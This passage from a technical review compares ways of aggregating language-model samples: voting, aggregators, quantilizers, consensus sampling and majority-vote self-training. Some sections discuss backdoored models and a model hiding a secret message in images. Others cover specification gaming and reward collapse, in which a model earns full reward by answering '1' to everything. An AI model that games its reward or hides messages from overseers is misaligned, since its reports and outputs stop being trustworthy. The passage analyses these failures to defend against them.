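| MuSiQue | AgentAuditor, untrained | 51 | 26 | +25 |
| MuSiQue | AgentAuditor, trained | 77 | 33 | +44 |
| TriviaQA | Judge | 51 | 64 | −13 |
| TriviaQA | AgentAuditor, untrained | 35 | 24 | +11 |
| TriviaQA | AgentAuditor, trained | 46 | 11 | +35 |

On TriviaQA, the judge corrected slightly more answers than the trained AgentAuditor but caused about six times as many regressions. The untrained version also beat voting on both sets, so comparing solutions where they diverge seems to help even without training. The trained version was trained on other questions from the same datasets, so its advantage might be smaller on a new kind of task.

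Only 26% of the trained version's overrides on MuSiQue led to a right answer. It still gained because most of its other overrides replaced one wrong answer with another. None of the three agents had the right answer on 83% of the MuSiQue questions that the vote got wrong, compared with 76% on TriviaQA. AgentAuditor can only choose among existing branches, so it cannot fix those errors.

### Which method to try first

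A trial on labelled questions should record rescues and regressions separately and count each question once, because repeated runs of the same question can make a few successes look like many. Ma and Zhang report 13 rescues out of 13 overrides on GPQA Diamond, but these came from repeated runs that may include the same question more than once.

As when comparing a panel with its best member, a small difference between the two counts could easily be due to chance.

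On the evidence so far, this is a reasonable order in which to try the options:

1. **An external check.** Running code, looking up a source or asking a person brings in information that the samples don't contain. The check has to test the actual question, since a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. A reward model's score is a weaker kind of check, and on AIME 2024 it did worse than counting votes.
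2. **A stronger model.** In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one solution from Qwen3-8B was more accurate on all four contests than AggLM's combination of eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B. On AIME 2025 the scores were 69.3% and 50.0%. Ma and Zhang's helpers point the same way, because keeping the weaker model's vote as the default never clearly improved on the stronger model alone.
3. **A trained aggregator.** This suits someone who already uses the best model they can afford and has plenty of problems with known answers. The training examples should include cases where the majority is right as well as cases where it is wrong.
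4. **Reweighting.** It costs little if the confidence scores or past answers already exist, but it needs a labelled test first, because the same rule can help on one set of questions and hurt on another. Without such a test, an ordinary majority vote is the safer default.

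## When the typical output is the one you want

A vote discards rare answers, good or bad. This is useful when the main worry is an occasional bad output, such as a command from a coding tool that deletes the wrong file. It doesn't help if the model makes the mistake often.

### Rare faults and habitual faults

Suppose a model's outputs for a prompt fall into two types, harmless and harmful, and the system returns whichever type wins a vote over nine samples. If each sample is harmful with probability p, the harmful type wins with probability

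$$\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{9-j}$$

| Harmful in one sample | Harmful type wins nine votes |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 4 times in 10 million |
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 98% |

Voting suppresses rare faults but makes common ones more likely. A fault that occurs in 2% of samples becomes about 50,000 times less likely, while the rate of one that occurs in 60% of samples rises to 73%.

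A model's average failure rate doesn't show whether its failures are spread across all prompts or concentrated on a few. If 2% of all outputs are harmful, the model might have a 2% chance of failing on every prompt, or it might fail every time on one prompt in fifty. Voting nearly eliminates the failures in the first case and does nothing in the second. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave whenever the prompt contains a hidden trigger, is an extreme example of the second case. Testing for such faults means sampling the same prompt many times. If about 150 samples are all harmless, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful outputs on that prompt is below 2%.

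The calculation also assumes that the software counts all harmless outputs together. Suppose every harmless output is worded differently, the harmful one is always identical, and the software uses exact matching. Two harmful samples are then enough to win, and a single one ties with the eight harmless ones. If the software breaks ties at random, a harmful output that appears in 2% of samples is returned 3% of the time, so voting makes it more common.

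### Quantilizers

A system that always picks the highest-scoring action can exploit flaws in the score. In one video pinball game, a program can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a compromise between maximising a score and copying trusted behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarises the idea. A quantilizer works as follows:

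1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people usually do.
2. Rank the actions by score.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution, for example the top 10%.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If D is the trusted distribution, Q is the quantilizer and every action has a cost c(a) of zero or more, then

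$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. The probability of a harmful action could rise from 2% to 20% if it scores well, whereas a system that maximises the score might choose it every time.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes when this guarantee is useful. True performance is the known score plus a part that the designer left out. Taylor's result assumes that the omitted part can only reduce performance, and that it reduces it by at most k on average under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer's expected performance is then at least its average score minus k/q. No other strategy that departs from the trusted distribution by the same factor has a better worst case.

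For example, suppose k is 1 and trusted actions score 10 on average, while the top tenth average 30 and the top hundredth average 50. Copying the trusted distribution guarantees an average net score of at least 9. Quantilizing guarantees at least 20 with q = 0.1, but only −50 with q = 0.01, because the possible hidden cost grows faster than the score.

Carey shows that the guarantees depend on what is assumed about the hidden part. If it can raise performance without limit but lower it only by a fixed amount, either copying or maximising gives a better guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying gives any guarantee.

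Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task. The quantilizers beat the score maximisers on all three. They clearly beat plain copying only on the hopping robot task, and only with q = 0.01. On video pinball, the one task that met Taylor's assumption, they did somewhat worse than copying. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and Carey's were approximations based on a limited set of demonstrations.

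MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One problem is that a single choice with q = 0.1 can make a harmful action up to 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and these factors multiply. Three separate choices can therefore make a harmful sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely.

Majority voting needs no score and uses the model's own distribution as the trusted one. It has a similar limit, because it can return a harmful output only if at least one sample is harmful. If each sample has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of nine is harmful is 17%, whatever the selection rule. With a very large number of samples, the vote always returns the mode, the model's most probable output. If the mode has a probability of 45%, the expected loss is therefore at most 1/0.45, or 2.2, times that of a single sample. For long texts,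 even the mode is very unlikely, so this limit is too loose to be useful.

### Consensus sampling across models

Quantilizers require a distribution that someone trusts. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) instead assume that some models in a group are safe, without knowing which. They are mainly concerned with harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image.

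Their method, consensus sampling, takes k models and an assumed number s of safe ones:

1. Pick a model at random and draw one output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the output with that probability.
4. If the output is rejected, try again. After R rejections, abstain, meaning return nothing.

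Suppose there are three models and two are assumed safe. If the models give an output probabilities of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, the method accepts it 94% of the time. If they give it 0.001, 0.001 and 0.30, the method accepts it only 1% of the time, because only one model is likely to write it. That output might be malicious or brilliant. Kalai and colleagues are willing to lose the brilliant outputs because the method can't distinguish them from malicious ones.

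The probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of harm, so nobody has to specify one. Returning an answer is harder to guarantee, because it requires a majority of safe models whose distributions overlap. Overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives that output. With three models and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, the method abstains at most 35% of the time when R = 10 and at most 4% when R = 30. Raising R therefore reduces abstentions but weakens the safety guarantee.

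In a small test, one of three image sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one of these pictures, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with R = 1 to zero with R = 4. Picking a source at random would have returned one a third of the time. The test favoured the method because both safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Separately developed language models may hardly overlap on long texts, and the method would then nearly always abstain. The method also requires the probability that each model assigns to a complete output.

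Consensus sampling and majority voting protect against different faults. Suppose three identical models give harmless outputs 98% of the time and harmful ones 2% of the time. Consensus sampling accepts every output, so the risk stays at 2%, while a vote over types would almost eliminate it. If the harmful rate is 60% in all three, consensus sampling leaves it at 60% and a large vote raises it to 100%. Consensus sampling is useful when one model has a fault that the others lack, such as a backdoor. It can't remove a fault that all the models share, and different models often share errors. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be less useful against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) because some of these work on many models.

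### Filtering invented details

Among long answers, the rare bad output is often sound except for a single invented detail. MBR selection can only accept or reject the whole text, but checking each claim separately allows just the doubtful ones to be removed.

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) developed a method of this kind in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*. According to *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), the method splits several sampled answers into single facts, groups the matching ones, and uses the size of each group to estimate how reliable the fact is. It then merges the selected parts into a new answer.

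The threshold determines how much detail remains. The next table uses invented numbers for ten samples that together contain 30 distinct true claims and 30 distinct false ones.

| Keep claims found in at least | True claims kept | False claims kept | Share of kept claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 samples | 22 | 5 | 81% |
| 5 samples | 12 | 1 | 92% |

Requiring a claim to appear in at least two samples removes 25 false claims and eight true ones. Requiring five samples removes only four more false claims, but also ten more true ones. A low threshold works well here because most of the false claims appear only once. If the model repeated the same false claims in most samples, they would pass either threshold.

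In tests with ChatGPT and Llama 2 on four sets of factual and open-ended questions, Thirukovalluru and colleagues found that merging parts of several samples did significantly better than picking one whole sample with Universal Self-Consistency. They emphasise that a good long answer also needs to include enough relevant facts, and that earlier work had concentrated on removing false ones. Their comparison is good evidence for merging, but weaker evidence about how many invented claims the filter removes.

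The earlier summarisation experiment by Soetedjo and colleagues gives more direct evidence that consensus selection can improve factual accuracy, though part of the gain may come from the summaries being blander.

### Models already favour typical outputs

For creative work and other open-ended requests, how much you lose by choosing typical outputs depends partly on how varied the samples are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this variety in *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 100 of 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, drew 50 responses to each from 25 models at a temperature of 1.0, and used embeddings to measure how similar the responses were.

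In 79% of cases, the same model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success. These are raw outputs, before any vote or MBR selection.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found nearly the same average similarity, 0.805, with 15 newer models, but disputed what it means. Two responses to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. There is also no comparison with human responses, and people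 might repeat themselves too.

Schaeffer and colleagues did find strong concentration on one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a request for a metaphor about time. Of 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. In a random draw of nine of these responses, the majority would mention a river about 98% of the time, so a vote would remove nearly all the remaining variety.

Rewording the prompts to ask for something less obvious helped somewhat. Across twelve topics, the most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

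### Why raters reward familiar text

One cause of this concentration may be the human ratings that developers use to train assistants. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters prefer typical text, using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of rated answers. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to judge the response that a base model found more probable as more helpful. The estimated weight on log probability, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Although the pairs were matched on correctness, the typical responses may also have been clearer or more complete.

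Zhang, Yu and colleagues then show how such a preference would affect training. Let π with the subscript ref be the base model's distribution, r the true quality of a response, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of training on these ratings is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,\gamma}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

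Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the base model. With γ = 2, training changes these to about 66%, 24% and 11%. A majority vote over many samples would then return the first joke every time, although it is no better than the others.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several responses and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. The probabilities may not be necessary, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for just a list worked about as well or better. In its test of simple questions with up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers with a plain list and 84.3% with their method, while Llama 8B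 covered 88.6% and 89.8%, respectively.

Training data can also narrow a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study that traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and men named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the data they should match.

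It also cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Consensus selection could have a similar effect, since each user would get a reasonable story but many users would get nearly the same one.

### Minority views and unusual discoveries

Opinion questions show the loss most clearly. If 60% of a model's samples support a policy and 40% oppose it, a majority vote over nine samples returns support 73% of the time, and a very large vote almost always does. A reader who sees only the winner can't tell that the samples were split. Reporting all the vote shares would show the split, but the shares describe the model's outputs, which may not match what people think.

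*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared ways of making a model answer 193 survey questions as members of different groups. When prompted to answer as a liberal, the model gave the same answer every time to 17 of the questions. It did this on 10 questions when answering as a conservative and 9 as a woman. OpinionGPT, which has a separate module for each group, did it on at most seven questions for any group. Repeating a single answer was therefore uncommon, but a majority vote would leave only one answer to every question.

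*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* cites evidence that asking a model to describe the distribution of opinion gives a better estimate of it than adding up separate samples.

Choosing the typical answer can do more harm when the minority answer is correct. Suppose a patient has a rare disease that a model suggests in 15% of its samples, while the other 85% name a common illness. A majority vote over nine samples returns the rare disease only 0.6% of the time. A list of both would be more useful to a doctor, especially if a cheap test could tell them apart. Similarly, if three of 100 attempted proofs are correct, it is more useful to check all 100, because a correct proof can be verified however rare it is. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often voting discards correct diagnoses or proofs, but many correct maths answers lose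 votes, so the concern is reasonable.

### Choosing what to do

The choice depends on how much harm a rare bad output would do, how valuable a rare good one would be, and whether more than one answer is legitimate.

When a bad output would be harmful but many answers are acceptable, a vote can decide whether each output is acceptable instead of which one to return. For example, a system could draw several customer service replies, ask a model nine times whether each one breaks a rule, discard any that fail most of these checks, and pick at random from the rest. This doesn't favour the most common reply, but the model may miss the same kind of violation every time.

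The table assumes that bad outputs are rare for each prompt. If they are common, the system needs a different model or an outside check.

| Cost of a rare bad output | Value of a rare good one | Several legitimate answers? | Reasonable choice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | No | Take a majority vote, and send close votes to a person | Copying a drug dose from a chart |
| High | Low | Yes | Vote on whether each output is acceptable, then pick one at random | Customer service replies |
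| High | High | No | Keep every distinct answer and check each one | Diagnosing an illness |
| High | High | Yes | Collect varied options, screen them for harm and let a person choose | Planning a response to a flood |
| Low | Low | No | Use one sample, or a small vote if a test shows that it helps | Sorting personal photos |
| Low | Low | Yes | Use one sample | A routine thank-you note |
| Low | High | No | Draw many samples and run a reliable check | A proof that software can verify |
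| Low | High | Yes | Show several different outputs without voting | Ideas for a short story |

One system may need more than one of these rules. For example, a medical assistant could use majority voting for the dose it copies from a chart but list every diagnosis that appears in its samples.

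## Training a model on its own majority answers

In the cases described so far, a wrong majority vote produces one wrong answer and leaves the model unchanged. If developers train the model on the winning answer, each vote also changes how likely the model is to give each answer in later votes. Right answers then become more common on some questions and wrong answers on others.

### The training loop

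Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the unlabelled questions of the test it is about to take:

1. Sample 64 outputs for a question.
2. Take a majority vote over their final answers and treat the winner as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the outputs, and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
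4. Update the model so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which produces new samples and new votes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems works in much the same way, except that the label comes from an answer key.

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what one round of training would do if it fully optimised the reward. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is

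$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous model. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. The table uses a factor of 2, so odds of 1.5 to 1 become 3 to 1, then 6 to 1, and so on. Its last column applies to the question with the wrong majority.

| Round | Correct samples, majority wrong | Correct samples, majority right | Chance that 16 samples include a correct one |
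|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 99% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% | 92% |
| 3 | 8% | 92% | 72% |
| 5 | 2% | 98% | 28% |

The reward is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the true answer. By round 5, both questions have 98% agreement, so agreement no longer helps tell them apart.

Average accuracy on a benchmark can rise even as the model becomes less likely to answer some questions correctly. If the majority answer is initially right on two thirds of the questions and wrong on the other third, average accuracy rises from 53% to 66% over the five rounds, but coverage with 16 samples (the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 16) falls from almost 100% to 76%.

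Real updates move only part of the way to this result, and a vote over 64 samples would still pick the less common answer about 5% of the time. But He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability tends to 1. Their proof treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

### What TTRL gained

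The next table shows the percentage accuracy of a single sample before and after TTRL. Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the same questions they tested it on, but did not use the reference answers in training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
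| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in maths and small on GPQA, where wrong answers tend to cluster. The 7-billion-parameter maths model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, so it did more than memorise its own answers.

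Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle one. It may have done worse on the easiest problems because it failed to stop and state its answer. Its answers to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%.

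A later replication supports this reading. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used the instruction-tuned version of the same model. This version scored 73.2% on MATH-500 before TTRL, about the same as the base version scored after TTRL, and TTRL raised its score only to 77.9%. The two papers used different sampling settings, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

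### How a model can beat its own initial vote

On AMC, single samples from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were over 20 percentage points more accurate than the original model's majority vote over 16 samples. This suggests that training did more than strengthen the initial majority on each question, which could not have raised accuracy above the share of questions where the majority answer was already correct.

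One of Zuo and colleagues' explanations is that the labels improve along with the model, because its answers are put to a new vote each round. Another is the "lucky hit", in which a wrong label still produces a correct reward. Suppose the true answer is 25 and ten samples include two 25s, three 40s and five other wrong answers, all different. The vote picks 40, but the five other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, 37% of its labels and 92% of its rewards were correct.

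A reward accuracy of 92% doesn't show that the rewards push the model toward correct answers. In the example, only wrong samples earn a reward, and the two correct ones get none. On a question that a model gets right 2% of the time, giving every sample a reward of 0 would be 98% accurate and would teach the model nothing. Lucky hits therefore can't explain how training changes a wrong majority answer to the correct one.

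Transfer between questions is a better candidate, because practice on one problem changes the weights used for all the others. He et al. trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of six problems for which the most rewarded sample was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems nevertheless went from wrong to right. However, the training rewarded confident text rather than agreement with a vote, and training directly on the two test problems had already been shown to correct the model's answers to them. When the model was trained the same way on 25 individual problems, its usual answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

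### Improvement followed by collapse

Longer training on more questions can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on three sets of maths problems and tested it on separate contests. Accuracy peaked at about double its starting level with all three sets, and with two of them the results matched training on the true answers.

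The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did in training on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model was answering every question with incoherent text followed by the number 1. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO.

The reward depends only on whether the samples for a question agree, so a model can earn the maximum by giving the same answer to every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports this outcome for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model's average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose true answer was 1.

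He et al., who include some of TTRL's developers, tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through DAPO. They conclude that the timing of collapse depends more on a model's initial knowledge than on engineering choices.

Training on a small test set is less likely to end in collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settles on an answer to each problem, after which all its samples earn the same reward and there is nothing left to reinforce. Small sets can still lead to collapse, though. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on five models and six benchmarks, and reported the final accuracy rather than the best reached during training. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 cases, fell in four and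 collapsed in three. Two of the collapses were on AIME 2025, which also has only 30 problems. The worst fall not counted as a collapse was from 39.5% to 10.9%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the maths part of MMLU-Pro.

### Which questions get worse

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual questions through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of the questions were reliably answered correctly from the start, 21.6% counted as degraded, and only 0.7% counted as newly learned. Comparing the last two figures seems uneven, because "learned" apparently required going from no ability to success, while "degraded" covered drops in accuracy more generally.

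After this training, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 questions, while Qwen3-4B, whose majority answer was already right on most of them, got worse on only 0.8%. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, much as the average did in the invented benchmark above.

The share of correct answers among Llama's MATH-500 samples also fell, from 41.1% while the majority answers were still changing to 3.3% after they had settled. For a single question with those rates, the chance of finding at least one correct answer in 16 samples would fall from almost 100% to about 42%. This is indirect evidence that coverage shrank, because the published rates are averages.

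### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with known answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same training step as accuracy on the other tests, so this small set was enough to choose a good stopping point.

Training was also much more stable, and reached similar accuracy, when Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the original model before training began and kept those labels fixed. A model can't earn full reward by answering 1 to everything if the labels for different questions differ and never change. The result casts some doubt on how much TTRL needs constantly updated labels. Fixed labels stop errors from feeding back into later votes, but they don't correct a wrong majority.

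Filtering by agreement removes the most doubtful labels. Training on the third of the DAPO dataset with the highest agreement prevented collapse for three passes through the data, and the results were close to those from training on the full dataset with true answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a related method that rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. Neither filter catches an error that the model repeats in nearly every sample.

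Wang, Wang and colleagues keep the low-agreement questions but make smaller updates on them. Their method, which also stores earlier unanimous answers, scored 45.3% in the case where TTRL fell to 10.9%. It still collapsed on AIME 2025 for the same two models. They state that it addresses random sampling error in a finite vote, and that a wrong mode generally can't be identified without outside information.

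Another approach is to give minority answers some weight in training. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reducing dozens of samples to one label discards every other answer, whatever its quality. While a question's majority answer is still changing, Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Their full method, TTRL-Guard, also reduces the rewards on unstable questions and skips some updates once a disputed answer has become dominant. The table shows average accuracy over four maths tests, in per cent.

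| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with minority rewards | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3 | 42.3 | 44.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

The rule would protect the correct answer in the 60/40 example, but not a correct answer with 15% of the votes. It also rewards wrong minority answers.

*Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to avoid choosing a wrong majority answer by combining the model's votes with those of a second copy that has undergone "unlearning". Suppose the wrong answer gets 60% of the first vote and 20% of the second, while the right one gets 40% and 50%. The harmonic means are 0.30 for the wrong answer and 0.44 for the right one, so the method chooses the right answer. Its proof assumes that unlearning suppresses the wrong answer and preserves the right one. If unlearning suppressed a correct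 majority answer instead, the method would favour a wrong answer.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that all these methods still rely on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check by using tools to test popular answers before rewarding them. This approach is more promising where a reliable check exists, for the same reason that executed programs were better than extra reasoning at overruling a vote.

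### Training on text selected by MBR

Developers can also train a model to produce the kind of text that minimum Bayes risk selection returns, which avoids comparing dozens of samples at each use. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* cites a 2024 paper on this idea by Finkelstein and Freitag, with the term "training-time distillation" in its title.

Training on MBR selections can reduce variety in a different way from TTRL. A majority vote over many samples reinforces the answer that is already most common, but MBR selection can pick a text that the model rarely writes. In the earlier example of 100 texts about an architect, the one without details won although it appeared only once, so training on it would make a rare, bland text common.

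A second round of training would favour bland text even more. In the first round, a detail could still be selected if more than about a third of the samples contained it. Once half of the samples are bare, a detailed text can at best tie with a bare one, and only if all the other samples contain the same detail. This is a prediction from the F1 utility, not a measured effect. Counting distinct claims before and after training, as in the earlier check for blandness, would show how much variety is lost.

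### Signs of collapse

Agreement among the model's answers always rises when this kind of training works as designed, so it can't measure success. Three comparisons are more useful.

| Warning sign | What to record at each checkpoint | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises while accuracy stalls or falls | Agreement, and accuracy on labelled questions | Average accuracy can rise while many questions get worse |
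| Answers become less varied | Distinct answers per question, and how often different questions get the same answer | Variety within a question also falls when the model learns the right answer |
| Coverage shrinks | Share of labelled questions with a correct answer among, say, 16 samples | Lucky guesses can keep coverage high on multiple-choice tests |

The clearest sign of the collapse on DAPO is that the same answer wins on many unrelated questions, which can be checked without an answer key. Varied wording is poor evidence that a model hasn't collapsed, since the collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment wrote nearly random text before its identical answers. They also saw the training reward and the model's distance from its original version jump just as accuracy fell.

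Lin and colleagues found an earlier signal in the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It peaked and then dropped before accuracy visibly fell. A falling flip rate shows only that the majority answers are changing less often, so someone still has to check whether they are correct.

The labelled questions should include some training questions, with their answers kept out of the reward, because average accuracy on new questions won't show which training questions have got worse. About 174 labelled questions are enough to notice a collapse but too few to reliably detect a loss of one or two points. If accuracy rises while coverage falls, the trained model is better for someone who takes a single answer but worse for someone who can check many.
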